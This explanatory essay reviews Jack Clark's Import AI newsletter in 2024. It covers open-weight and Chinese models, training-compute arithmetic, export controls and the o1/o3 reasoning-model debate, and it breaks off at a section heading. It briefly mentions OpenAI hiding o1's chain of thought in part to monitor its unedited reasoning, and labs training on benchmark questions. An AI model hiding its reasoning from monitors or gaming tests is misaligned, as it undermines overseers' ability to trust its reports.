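# Import AI in 2024: open-weight models, reasoning models and SB 1047

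## What Import AI was in 2024 and who wrote it

*Import AI* is a weekly newsletter about AI research. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, has written it since August 2016. Most of each issue summarises new papers, but Clark also comments on what the research means for governments and for competition between companies and countries. In 2024 he took positions on three disputes: whether Chinese developers, and developers who let anyone download their models, would catch up with the leading American companies; whether progress in AI was slowing; and how far the law could govern AI by tracking the computing power that goes into it. California legislators faced the last question when they debated a safety bill, SB 1047, and Anthropic sent them letters about the bill.

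Clark came to AI from journalism. He reported on distributed computer systems for The Register, a technology news site, and then on neural networks for Bloomberg, where, according to his newsletter's Substack page, he was the world's only neural-network reporter. The first issue of *Import AI*, on 1 August 2016, contained eight short notes and links on subjects such as gender bias in word data and a new way to speed up training, with little or no analysis and a few jokes. In the fourth issue, on 22 August, Clark announced that OpenAI, then a young research lab, had hired him to explain AI to journalists, researchers and regulators, and that he would keep writing the newsletter "in my spare time". He later became OpenAI's policy director, then left to help found Anthropic. He has therefore written nearly all of the newsletter while working for an AI developer.

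Import AI's readership grew quickly in these years. The OECD's *Jack Clark*, a speaker biography for a 2022 event, puts it at more than 25,000 people. Import AI's *About* page gives 70,000 a week. The figure appears in a biography that lists positions Clark gave up in 2024, so it dates from that year or later and is the best guide to 2024. By August 2026, *Commissioner — Jack Clark*, a biography from the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, put the number above 100,000.

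By 2024 issues followed a fixed format. Each item opened with a headline and a one-line explanation, then described what the researchers did and found, often in long quotations. Clark then gave his own judgement in a paragraph labelled "Why this matters", and the item ended with links to the paper and the code. His judgement could go far beyond the findings. In *Import AI 382*, from the summer of 2024, he reported that researchers at Stanford and New York University had used GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model, to predict the results of 70 American survey experiments, and that the predictions correlated with the real effects at 0.85. Under "Why this matters", he went on to write about the collapse of meaning and "vast minds casting a shadow onto us".

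The issue ends with *Tech Tales*, a short piece of science fiction, usually with a note on what inspired it. The stories are sometimes blunter about policy than the items are. In *Import AI 356*, from January 2024, Clark wrote a fictional encyclopedia entry from 2027 about an "AI credit score", a government scheme that ties every chatbot user to a named account and rates how safe their questions are. In the story, terrorists earn high scores, a professor who studies abuse loses tenure, and commentators complain that the cost of compliance protects existing AI companies from newcomers. Clark lists the way regulations pile up as one of the story's inspirations.

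### One item step by step: METR's tests

An item in issue 382 is a good example of the method. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had built about 50 tasks in cybersecurity, software engineering and machine learning. One task was to break into a website by feeding it system commands, and another was to train a model that classifies audio recordings. METR had people do the tasks, recorded how well they did and how long they took, and then gave the tasks to agents, which are language models with tools that let them carry out work as well as answer questions.

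The best agents ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o. They completed about the same share of the tasks as METR's human testers could with about 30 minutes per task, though not necessarily the same tasks. Systems from earlier in the year matched people who had about 10 minutes per task. METR also found that, on tasks that people and agents both did well, an agent cost on average about 1/30 as much as human labour at the median hourly wage of an American with a bachelor's degree. In one case, the Claude agent fixed bugs in a database library for less than $2, using about 382,000 tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes). The same work took the human tester more than two hours.

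Clark's headline, that AI systems can beat humans at simple tasks and cost 1/30 as much, overstates the result. METR had found agents that matched people on a short time budget, but people with more time did better. The cost ratio also leaves out the tasks the agents failed, so it omits the wages of whoever has to notice the failures and redo the work.

In "Why this matters", Clark argued that METR now had to test AI systems on whole, open-ended jobs, much as an employer tests an applicant, and that this makes the systems look more like colleagues than tools. This is a fair observation about the tests, but the form of a test also reflects what the tester is worried about. Clark also argued that the gap between the new models and their predecessors, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, might mean that models "may" have recently reached an inflection point in the difficulty of the work they could do. He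 needed that hedge, because results from two generations of models on one set of tasks are equally consistent with steady improvement.

He did not mention in the item that his own company had made one of the two best models. He also did not repeat that METR had worked with both Anthropic and OpenAI, which he had told readers four issues earlier.

### Clark's two roles

Anthropic sells access to its Claude models and does not release them for download. Clark was its head of policy, so his job included persuading governments. In issue 375 he listed some of that work: testifying to Congress, attending the international AI safety summits at Bletchley and Seoul, and arguing on Anthropic's behalf that third parties should measure AI systems. In the same newsletter he reported on competitors' models and on proposed laws that would bind Anthropic.

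Clark was open about his connection to Anthropic. The newsletter's Substack page and its *About* page both name the company, and he mentioned it in issues where it was relevant. In *Import AI 388*, he covered a paper on 43 rounds of a game in which players run rival AI labs, and said the players' difficulties matched his experience at OpenAI and Anthropic. Two issues earlier, he had linked to an Anthropic video in which he and a colleague discuss AI policy. When he wrote about Cullen O'Keefe's proposal for international agreements on AI, he disclosed that O'Keefe was a former colleague.

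Clark did not reliably remind readers of his interest in Anthropic in the items where it was relevant. The METR item is one example, and issue 378 is another. In that issue, Clark praised the coding startup Magic for promising to test its models for dangerous abilities before release. He told readers that Magic's policy resembled Anthropic's, but not that he had a stake in seeing Anthropic's approach spread. In issue 386, he added a sharp footnote about Meta, the owner of Facebook, whose Llama models anyone can download. He wrote that Meta's "open" was not open source, whatever its publicity suggested, and that the licence was far more onerous than that of the free operating system Linux. The point about the licence is sound, but Clark is a founder of Anthropic, whose paid product competes with Meta's free one.

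The summaries are easier to trust than the judgements, because nearly every item links to its source and a reader can check the numbers. With the judgements, it helps to ask whether they favour Anthropic. Clark's comment in issue 374 that larger models form richer and more realistic pictures of the world suits a company that trains large models, and a reader might want to see the underlying paper before accepting it. Other passages go against his interest. In issue 377 he congratulated the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group, for saying clearly that it wants governments to shut down the development of the most advanced AI, including Anthropic's. Bias in his weekly choice of papers would be harder to detect than bias in any one comment.

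His longest policy essay of the year is hard to place on this scale. It looked back at GPT-2, the language model that OpenAI released in stages in 2019 because its staff, including Clark, feared misuse. Willison (2024) called the essay fascinating in *GPT-2 five years later*, a link post of 3 June. Clark concluded that OpenAI had predicted the right misuses but expected them far too soon, and that holding the model back had mainly provoked others to copy it. He also estimated that the cost of training such a model had fallen from perhaps $50,000 to about $250 in five years, which he thought made control hopeless. Willison put the 2024 cost at around $20. The GPT-2 experience made Clark wary of giving governments new powers, and he said he increasingly disagreed with proposals to license AI developers, make it harder to release large open models, or halt AI development worldwide. The one idea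 he was still confident in was that governments should monitor and measure AI systems.

Clark deserves credit for admitting error at some risk to his reputation. It is less clear what his policy conclusion shows. If licensing protects established companies, as the commentators in his own January story complain, then Clark, who co-founded one, was arguing against its interest. But a company that escapes licensing also avoids the expense, and outside measurement was already Anthropic's declared policy. Clark wrote the essay in the first person and presented its doubts as his own, so it does not show what Anthropic would say about a given bill.

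### Terms and the arithmetic of training

The three disputes use some of the same terms. A language model consists of billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, which a developer sets by training the model to predict text. An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, even if its data and training code stay private. Whether Llama should be called "open source" is disputed because that term normally implies that more than the weights is available. With a closed model, the developer keeps the parameters and sells access. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable models at a given time, so a model can lose that status when better ones appear.

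*Training compute* is the total arithmetic used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of them one addition or multiplication. The usual estimate is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × training tokens

The 6 is roughly the number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards takes about twice as many operations, another four. For example, Clark reported in January 2024 that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained a 67-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens. Its training compute was about 6 × (67 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²), or 8 × 10²³ FLOP. Clark reported in issue 379 that an H100, a leading AI chip of the time made by Nvidia, ran one optimised step of the calculation at up to 740 trillion operations a second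 with 16-bit numbers. With coarser 8-bit numbers, it reached nearly 1,200 trillion. At the 16-bit speed, a thousand H100s would need nearly 13 days to train the DeepSeek model, though a real training run at that precision is slower.

The words "used per token" matter for a *mixture-of-experts model*, which uses only part of its parameters for each token and so takes less compute to train and run. If DeepSeek's 67-billion-parameter model had been a mixture-of-experts model that used a tenth of its parameters for each token, the estimate would drop to 8 × 10²² FLOP.

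The formula covers training compute but not *test-time compute*, the computing power a model uses while it answers. Test-time compute became important with the *reasoning model*, a language model trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error, with a reward for success) to work through a problem in text before it answers. Such a model can use more computing power on a hard question than on an easy one.

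Compute appeals to lawmakers because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. SB 1047 used it to define a *covered model*, one large and costly enough for the bill's duties to apply to its developer. US *export controls* act earlier, on the supply of computing hardware, by restricting the sale of advanced AI chips to China. Both approaches are easier to enforce when frontier training happens in a few large data centres. *Distributed training* would make enforcement harder because it splits the training of one model among computers in several distant places, which combine their results at intervals.

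### The field in January 2024

GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023, was still the leading model. Clark reported that month on a test of 333 picture puzzles in which images and letters combine to spell a word. The version of GPT-4 that accepts images solved 24% of them, Google's Gemini Pro 13.2%, and the best open-weight model 1.8%. The open-weight model had only 13 billion parameters, so the gap reflects size as well as openness.

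Meta's Llama 2 was the best-known family of open-weight models, and other developers compared their models with it. Llama 3 was not released until that spring. In DeepSeek's tests, its 67-billion-parameter model beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on most of the English tests and all of the Chinese ones. On harder tests of coding, mathematics and following instructions, it came second, far behind GPT-4. Clark commented that language models had become a well-understood technology, which teams in many countries could now build from start to finish. No company yet offered a reasoning model; OpenAI released o1 in September. The export controls had been in force since October 2022. The US government tightened them a year later, after Nvidia designed slightly weaker chips for the Chinese market that the original rules allowed.

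## Open-weight models and Chinese labs: was computing power the only gap?

### Llama 3 and the price of openness

Meta released Llama 3 on 18 April 2024 in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Goldman (2024), in *As Meta debuts its Llama 3 model*, reported that the company wanted to stay ahead of other developers of free models. The largest version, Llama 3.1 405B, followed on 23 July. According to Lockwood's engineering notes, *Llama 3.1*, Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens, up from 1.8 trillion for Llama 2, and chose not to make it a mixture-of-experts model. The model therefore uses all 405 billion parameters for every token. Microsoft's model catalogue page, *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*, lists the 405B model's training time as 30.84 million hours on H100 chips, or about 78 days of continuous training on the 16,384 chips Meta used.

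The licence was free for most users, but anyone who passed the model on had to include Meta's attribution notice, obey trade law and respect a list of banned uses. Companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users, which would have included WeChat's owner Tencent, needed separate permission. Meta also began to let developers use Llama's outputs to improve other models. Willison welcomed this change in *Introducing Llama 3.1* and said researchers had mostly ignored the old restriction.

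Clark gave neither launch an item of its own. In *Import AI 370*, the first issue after the April release, Clark (2024) wrote instead about Meta's plan to have about 350,000 H100 chips by the end of the year, four times Tesla's target. In issue 380, Clark wrote that Meta would release the 400-billion-parameter Llama "soon", although the same issue covers a mathematics result that Google DeepMind announced on 25 July, two days after Meta had released the model. Clark mostly mentioned Llama when covering other people's research that used it. In one experiment, researchers had the 8-billion-parameter version judge its own answers and then judge its own judgements. Training on the results raised its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 22.6% to 39.5%.

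Clark had discussed the economics of open-weight models on 1 April, before Llama 3 came out. The data company Databricks had spent about $10 million on DBRX, an open-weight mixture-of-experts model that uses 36 billion of its 132 billion parameters for each token. DBRX beat Llama 2 and Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral, and roughly equalled GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had released in November 2022. Clark (2024) concluded in *Import AI 367* that open-weight models trailed closed ones by about a year and a half. He described two frontiers, a closed one and an open one that cost perhaps a tenth as much to reach, and doubted that anyone would openly release a model that cost $1 billion to train.

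Interconnects' *Llama 3*, an article in a newsletter on language models, argued the opposite, that scale would not hold back open developers in the near future. This was the better forecast for 2024. Training Llama 3.1 405B took about 6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²), or 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, within the range Clark gave in November for Western frontier models. At $2 per chip-hour, the training would have cost about $62 million. But the best open models had caught up in scale because one very rich company, Meta, chose to pay for it, and in July 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly. This makes Clark's doubt about billion-dollar releases look stronger.

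Clark (2024) also worried about misuse. In *Import AI 371*, he wrote that Meta was pursuing "a path of open model proliferation" and shared an interest with Chinese developers, who must answer to the Communist Party for what their models produce. Both would like to release a model that nobody can retrain for forbidden purposes. Researchers at Zhejiang University and the Chinese company Ant Group had tried to build one with a method called SOPHON. During training, they simulated an attacker's attempts to retrain the model in a restricted domain and adjusted the weights to make those attempts work poorly, while ordinary training preserved the model's other abilities. The method worked on small image models. Clark objected that a developer has to know the misuse in advance, and that nobody had tried the method on a large model. He still thought that open release would eventually need something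 like it.

### How DeepSeek-V2 saves money

DeepSeek based its January model, which had 67 billion parameters, roughly on Llama, but changed the design for DeepSeek-V2 in May. Clark reported in *Import AI 372* that V2 beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 on a few hard tests, including a mathematics test on which it scored 43.6% to Llama's 42.2%. The margin is small, but V2 took far less computing power to train.

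Part of the saving comes from the mixture of experts. A Transformer, the standard design for language models, alternates attention layers, which move information between tokens, with feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. DeepSeek replaced nearly all the feed-forward layers with sets of small networks called experts. For each token, a router picks six experts out of 160, and two shared experts process every token. The shared experts learn what is useful for every token, so the others don't have to learn it again, and having many small experts lets each specialise more narrowly. As a result, V2 uses only 21 billion of its 236 billion parameters for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 8.1 trillion tokens, which took about 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, trained on about 15 trillion tokens, took about six times as much.

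V2 uses 69% fewer parameters per token than DeepSeek's 67-billion-parameter model, but DeepSeek reported that training V2 cost only 42.5% less for the same amount of text. One reason the cost fell less than the amount of arithmetic is that the experts sit on different chips and data has to travel between them. DeepSeek's engineers wrote their own low-level code for Nvidia's chips to speed up this traffic.

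Multi-head latent attention saves memory when the model answers. To produce a new token, an attention layer compares a "query" vector with a "key" vector from each earlier token, and uses the results to weight the earlier tokens' "value" vectors. Recomputing the keys and values for every new token would be slow, so the server stores them in a key-value cache. The cache grows with the length of the text and the number of users, and it can fill the chip's memory long before the chip reaches the limit of its computing capacity.

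Each attention layer in V2 has 128 heads, which make separate comparisons. Each head has a key and a value of 128 numbers, so a conventional cache would store 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers per token in each layer. DeepSeek trained the model to compress the keys and values into one "latent" vector of 512 numbers and to work from that vector when it needs them. With 64 more numbers for the token's position, the cache holds 576 per token in each layer. Meta used a simpler method to save memory in Llama 3, making groups of heads share keys and values, which leaves 2,048 numbers per token in each layer of the 405-billion-parameter model.

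Clark predicted that "Made in China" would become as familiar for AI models as for electric cars and drones. He noted the export controls but thought the paper proved that China had teams capable of real invention.

### From ChipExpert to Qwen

Clark was less confident about China in August. A state-backed centre for chip-design software and Southeast University, both in Nanjing, had built ChipExpert, a model that answers students' questions about chip design. They took Llama 3 and trained it further on about 5 billion tokens of textbooks, papers and circuit code, then on 70,000 questions and answers. On their own test, it approached GPT-4 and sometimes beat it. Clark reasoned that China could not get direct access to GPT-4 and that export controls made an equivalent far harder to train, so China would "need to pursue a strategy of building on openly released pretrained models". He wrote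 that Llama 3 was standing in for the computing power that China had been denied. Starting from Llama 3 saved a lot of computing, because Meta had already trained it on about 3,000 times as many tokens as the Nanjing team added.

This was a reasonable description of ChipExpert but a poor forecast for China. DeepSeek had trained V2 from scratch, as Clark had reported three months earlier. A university group with a specialised task has good reason to adapt someone else's model, whether it is in China or America. Clark mentioned in the same item that Nvidia had built its own chip-design assistant on Llama 2 in 2023.

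Two issues later, in *Import AI 384*, Clark wrote about DeepSeek's Fire-Flyer 2 cluster, which links 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips through PCIe, the ordinary connection inside a server, instead of Nvidia's faster, more expensive system. DeepSeek reported 83% of the performance of Nvidia's A100 machines on a standard calculation, at 60% of the cost and energy, or nearly 40% more computation for the money. Clark presented the cluster as an example of how Chinese companies would get around the export controls, since they could not buy H100s. But the controls of October 2022 covered the A100 too, and DeepSeek's parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had started on the cluster in 2021. Fire-Flyer 2 is good evidence of DeepSeek's engineering, but DeepSeek had the chips because High-Flyer bought early.

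In November, *Import AI 391* covered Tencent's Hunyuan-Large, a mixture-of-experts model that uses 52 billion of its 389 billion parameters per token. Clark wrote that it might now be the best open-weight model in the world. It beat Llama 3.1 405B on tests of general knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, though Llama did better on some harder tests. Clark thought the only important difference between Hunyuan-Large and a Western model was the amount of compute, and that with equal compute the same team might compete with Anthropic and OpenAI.

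A week later he covered Qwen2.5-Coder, a family of open-weight programming models from Alibaba. Alibaba had trained the underlying Qwen2.5 on 18 trillion tokens and added another 5.5 trillion, mostly for code, including some written by an earlier Qwen model. In some tests Qwen2.5-Coder equalled or beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Clark wrote in *Import AI* 392 that Chinese teams clearly had the talent, that the Qwen paper indicated they had the data, and that compute was "one of the only things" keeping them from the top of the leaderboards.

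### Testing the claim with arithmetic

The usual formula for training compute gives a rough estimate for each model. Tencent's paper gives 7 trillion training tokens for Hunyuan-Large.

| Model | Released in 2024 | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Training compute (10²⁴ FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 67B | January (paper) | 67 billion | 2 trillion | 0.8 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | May | 21 billion | 8.1 trillion | 1.0 |
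| Hunyuan-Large | November | 52 billion | 7 trillion | 2.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, largest version | November | 32 billion | 23.5 trillion | 4.5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 38 |

The estimates support the numbers in Clark's item, which put Hunyuan-Large between 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP and many Western frontier models between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶, but they fit his conclusion less well. Tencent roughly matched Llama 3.1 405B with about a seventeenth of its training compute, so compute cannot explain the difference between those two models. Meta had chosen a design that uses a lot of arithmetic per token. Clark's claim therefore depends on comparing Hunyuan-Large with closed models, whose developers do not publish their training compute, and on guessing what Tencent would do with more chips.

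His claim about data is also weaker than it sounds, because a count of 23 trillion tokens shows that Alibaba had plenty of text, but not how good the text was. A list of talent, data and compute also leaves out methods that one company has and others lack. OpenAI, for example, had introduced the first reasoning model in September, though Zvi was already asking in *AI #91* whether DeepSeek had effectively cloned it within nine weeks.

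### Doubts about benchmarks, copying and chips

Clark warned that Chinese labs had sometimes been known to "juice their evals", producing models that scored well but were terrible in use. He thought Tencent's paper was measured enough in tone to be trusted, but wanted people to try the model. The results leave some room for suspicion because Hunyuan-Large won on MMLU, an old and widely available knowledge test, but lost on MMLU-Pro, its harder successor. Training on the MMLU questions would produce that pattern, but so might weaker ability on harder questions.

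The problem extended beyond China. A month earlier, in *Import AI 387*, Clark had covered an experiment in which Apple slightly varied the questions in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The results suggested that most language models had learned the test itself, though the changes affected larger models less. GSM8K was one of the tests on which Tencent reported a win. Clark had been less alert in April, when he reported that a model from the Shanghai AI Laboratory had beaten GPT-4V by 63.4% to 62% on a new test of image understanding. He listed the same laboratory among the test's makers but did not comment on the overlap.

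Besides benchmark scores, *Import AI* noted that people in the West also used the Qwen models and had downloaded one of them 26.5 million times. This suggests the family was useful. But the downloaded model has 1.5 billion parameters, and its popularity doesn't verify the scores of a programming model twenty times its size.

It is harder to assess how much Chinese labs gained from distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. This lets developers acquire some of the stronger model's abilities without paying for all of the research. Meta allowed it with Llama 3.1, but OpenAI forbids customers to use its models' answers to build competing ones. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had broken this rule, but it did not publish enough for outsiders to judge how much DeepSeek had gained. If distillation mattered a great deal, Clark's account gives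 Chinese teams too much credit for their data, because some of it would have come from American models. Distillation would not explain latent attention or Tencent's and DeepSeek's low training compute per token, because those result from how the models were designed.

Some Nvidia chips reached China legally, and others were smuggled. DeepSeek trained V2 on H800s, a weaker version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, with slower connections between chips. Chinese companies could buy H800s legally until October 2023. In December 2025, American prosecutors announced that they had broken up a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and the newer H200s.

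### DeepSeek-V3 and the dispute over export controls

DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024. The model has 671 billion parameters, of which it uses 37 billion per token, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Its training therefore took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a tenth of the compute used for Llama 3.1 405B. DeepSeek reported that V3 beat Llama on most tests and performed about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The company put the cost at $5.6 million, based on 2.79 million H800 GPU-hours at $2 each. This covers the final training run but not earlier experiments, salaries or the purchase of the chips.

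Critics of the export controls could point out that two years after the US cut off its best chips, the Chinese company DeepSeek had given away V3, a model that rivalled the best ordinary chatbots from American companies, and that scarcity may have pushed it to train more efficiently. Defenders replied that V3 tested only the first version of the controls, which had loopholes. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s for about two months, and it could have bought them legally before October 2023. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in a 2024 interview that the embargo on advanced chips troubled the company more than money did. DeepSeek had also published its methods, so American companies could use them on much larger clusters.

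Anthropic sided with the defenders of export controls. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in January 2025 that V3 followed the usual decline in costs, roughly matched American models seven to ten months older, and made export controls more important. Clark's position in the newsletter fits that policy, because chip controls can do most to hold back a rival that lacks only chips. But his 2024 items on these Chinese models described the effects of the controls without calling for tighter ones.

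The defenders of the controls are right that V3 does not prove them useless. Meta's 350,000 H100s would have had about a hundred times the raw speed of Fire-Flyer 2. The controls probably limited how many large models Chinese companies could train and how many users they could serve, but they did not stop a well-run company from building one excellent model.

### What had changed by late 2026

In issue 384, published in late summer 2024, Clark predicted that "in a couple of years" Chinese companies would regularly show better utilisation of their chips than Western labs, a forecast that is now due. Utilisation is the share of a chip's rated speed that a training run actually uses. Nvidia rates the H100 at 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so Meta's 30.84 million hours could have yielded 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations. Llama 3.1 405B needed 3.8 × 10²⁵, which gives a utilisation of about 35%.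 The same calculation gives 33% for V3, and the figure would be lower if it allowed for the 8-bit arithmetic that DeepSeek used for much of the work, which the chip runs twice as fast. DeepSeek saved money because V3 needed fewer operations, and it kept its chips no busier than Meta did.

The strongest Chinese utilisation figure, 55%, predates Clark's forecast. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, reported it in early 2024 for a run on more than 12,000 chips, and Clark had covered the company's work in *Import AI 363*. The chips were of the A100 generation, which are easier to use fully than H100s. The leading American companies do not publish utilisation for their largest runs, so outsiders cannot tell for certain who is ahead, but the public figures do not show the regular Chinese lead that Clark expected. He was right that Chinese companies would share the details of their systems. DeepSeek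 described V3's training at length and released some of the software behind it in February 2025.

In December 2026 the best open-weight models are Chinese, and they trail the strongest closed models by some months, compared with the year and a half Clark estimated from DBRX. Chinese developers also compete near the top of the whole field. *Qwen3.7-Max Challenges Google for Third Place, AI Saves Whales*, an issue of DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, describes Alibaba as competing with Google, although Alibaba did not release the weights of earlier Max models. American companies have spent far more on data centres since 2024, which should have widened the gap if compute were all that mattered.

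## Reasoning models: was progress slowing or speeding up?

### How o1 differed from earlier models

Until the autumn of 2024, developers improved language models mainly by training larger ones on more text. o1, which OpenAI announced on 12 September, gave them a second way to use computing power to improve answers. Earlier models could write out their working if asked, but had mostly learned this by imitating text. OpenAI trained o1 by reinforcement learning on its own *chain of thought*, the text it produces while it works on a problem.

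In this kind of training, the model attempts a problem many times, a grader marks the attempts, and training makes the steps in successful attempts more likely. Over many problems, the model picks up habits that lead to right answers, such as checking a result or dropping an approach that isn't working. OpenAI did not publish its algorithm. *o1 a technical primer*, a post on an AI safety forum, offers a simple reading of what the company did disclose, in which o1 has learned to search within its chain of thought and has no separate program that explores alternatives, as a chess computer does.

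In OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the company reported that o1's accuracy rose smoothly with more reinforcement learning and also with more test-time compute. Both charts have compute on a logarithmic scale, so each equal gain in accuracy requires multiplying the compute again. These are OpenAI's results for a single attempt at each question:

| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
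| AIME 2024, a US school mathematics contest | 9.3% | 44.6% | 74.4% |
| GPQA Diamond, hard science questions | 50.6% | 73.3% | 77.3% |
| GPQA Diamond, physics only | 59.5% | 89.4% | 92.8% |
| GPQA Diamond, biology only | 61.6% | 65.9% | 69.2% |
| MMLU, general knowledge | 88.0% | 92.3% | 90.8% |
| Codeforces, programming contests (rating) | 808 | 1,258 | 1,673 |

OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version, straight away and the full o1 in December. The gains were largest on problems that take many steps of calculation and modest in biology, where recall matters more. In OpenAI's blind comparisons, people strongly preferred o1-preview's answers to GPT-4o's for mathematics, coding and data analysis, but not for some writing tasks.

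More attempts raised o1's AIME scores further, to 83% when it gave its most common answer from 64 attempts at each problem and to 93% when a second system picked the best of 1,000. CSET (2024), a research centre at Georgetown University, concluded that developers would now have to spend heavily and continuously on generating answers, on top of the huge initial cost of training. OpenAI showed users only a summary of o1's chain of thought, citing competitive advantage and its wish to monitor the model's unedited reasoning.

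### Import AI's first comments on o1

Clark was slow to write about o1, which he did not mention in issues 385 or 386. It first came up in October, in his item on Apple's altered school mathematics problems. Apple had also added irrelevant details to some of the questions, which cut models' scores by up to 65%, with o1-preview's falling least. Clark took this as a sign that the largest models "may really exhibit some crude reasoning". But OpenAI had trained o1-preview differently from most of the other models, so its result can't show that size was the reason.

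A week later he covered Omni-Math, a set of 4,428 olympiad-level problems from Chinese researchers. OpenAI's o1-mini solved 60.5%, beating the larger o1-preview at 52.5%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's best model, solved 26.2%. Clark expected models trained like o1 to improve substantially, and asked whether the best would score above 90% in a year or nearer 70%.

In *Import AI 390* on 4 November, Clark (2024) argued, without mentioning o1, that language models were more capable than people thought. His example was a Google agent that had found a previously unknown security flaw in SQLite, a widely used database. The agent used some specialised tools and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is not a reasoning model.

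Clark took up reasoning models more directly in issue 391. Researchers from Waterloo, Stanford and elsewhere had argued that AI systems were intelligent but lacked wisdom. They defined wisdom as the ability to handle problems that analysis can't solve, such as those where goals conflict or nobody can list the possible outcomes. They thought the systems needed *metacognition*, the ability to manage one's own thinking, which includes knowing what one does not know, deferring to experts and considering other people's points of view. Clark asked whether reinforcement learning wasn't already giving language models this ability. He wrote that o1 thinks aloud when a situation is confusing and simulates several perspectives, though he granted that this didn't cover everything on the researchers' list.

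His comparison fits some items on the list better than others. A model that tries another approach after a failure has some control over its reasoning. But the training works best when a grader can check the answer, and the paper was about problems without checkable answers. The training also did not reliably teach models to recognize gaps in their knowledge. In April 2025 OpenAI reported that o3, o1's successor, gave false information on 33% of a set of questions about people, twice o1's rate.

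### The case for a slowdown

In November 2024 several news organisations reported that larger models were bringing smaller gains. The Information wrote that OpenAI's next large model, Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had done much to promote scaling, told Reuters that results from scaling up pretraining (the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text) had levelled off.

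There was a good theoretical reason to expect this. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had found that a language model's prediction error falls as a power of its training compute:

error ∝ compute^(−0.05)

Ten times the compute therefore cuts the error by about 11%, since 10^(−0.05) is about 0.89. A developer who has spent $100 million must spend $1 billion for the next 11% cut and $10 billion for the one after. The formula assumes enough training text for the larger model, and Sutskever told a conference in December that text was running out because "we have but one internet".

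Reasoning models did not obviously refute the argument. A commenter on *New o1-like model QwQ beats Claude 3.5 Sonnet with only 32B*, a forum post from that November, thought reinforcement learning might mostly be "unhobbling the base models rather than making them smarter". If so, reinforcement learning would bring out abilities the models already had from pretraining, and the gains would stop once all those abilities were in use.

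### Clark's reply in issue 395

OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December. Three days later, in issue 395 of Import AI, Clark wrote that everyone who said progress was slowing was wrong. He conceded that larger models were gaining less on hard benchmarks than their predecessors had. But he argued that developers could now scale test-time compute as well as training compute, and that o3 showed huge returns from doing so. The gains would add to each other, because reinforcement learning works better on a better pretrained model. He expected developers to scale both in 2025, so he predicted faster progress than in 2024. He also quoted Jason Wei, an OpenAI researcher, who pointed out that o3 had followed o1 after three months, while new pretrained models took one to two years.

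Clark's evidence was a set of scores OpenAI had announced. o3 scored 88% on GPQA and 2727 on Codeforces, which would rank it 175th among human competitors. On FrontierMath, a set of research-level maths problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, it scored 25%, when the previous best was 2%. It also did better than paid online workers on ARC-AGI, a test of working out the rule behind a few coloured grids. His one caveat was cost, since the top-scoring version had used 170 times as much compute as the cheaper one and developers could no longer easily predict what an answer would cost.

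The caveat deserved more weight. ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI test, reported that o3 scored 75.7% in the cheaper version, with six attempts at each puzzle, and 87.5% in the other, with 1,024 attempts. Using about 170 times the compute raised the score by about 12 percentage points. OpenAI had also trained o3 on some of the test's public puzzles.

Some of o3's scores fell once outsiders could test the released model. OpenAI released it in April 2025, seven months after o1-preview, so customers waited longer than Wei's three months. Epoch AI then measured it at about 10% on FrontierMath, and noted that OpenAI might have used more compute, better tools or a different selection of problems in its own test. ARC Prize said the released o3 was a different model from the one it had tested in December, and measured it at 53% on the medium setting. OpenAI's own figure for GPQA fell to 83%, while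 the Codeforces rating barely changed. It had also emerged in January that OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath and had access to most of the problems. Epoch AI said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on them.

These corrections reduce the jump on FrontierMath from twelvefold to about fivefold, which is still large for six months' work. Clark's central argument still held. In February 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model yet, which scored 36.7% on AIME 2024. That was four times GPT-4o's score, but the small reasoning model o3-mini reached 87.3%. Pretraining still helped, as Clark had said, but the sceptics were right that it was no longer the cheapest way to improve on problems like these.

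Clark knew more about this dispute than most people who wrote about it. He called the press coverage "strange" without telling readers that Anthropic was one of the companies in Bloomberg's report. Investors who believed AI progress had hit a wall would also have been less willing to fund Anthropic's next models.

### From R1-Lite-Preview to R1

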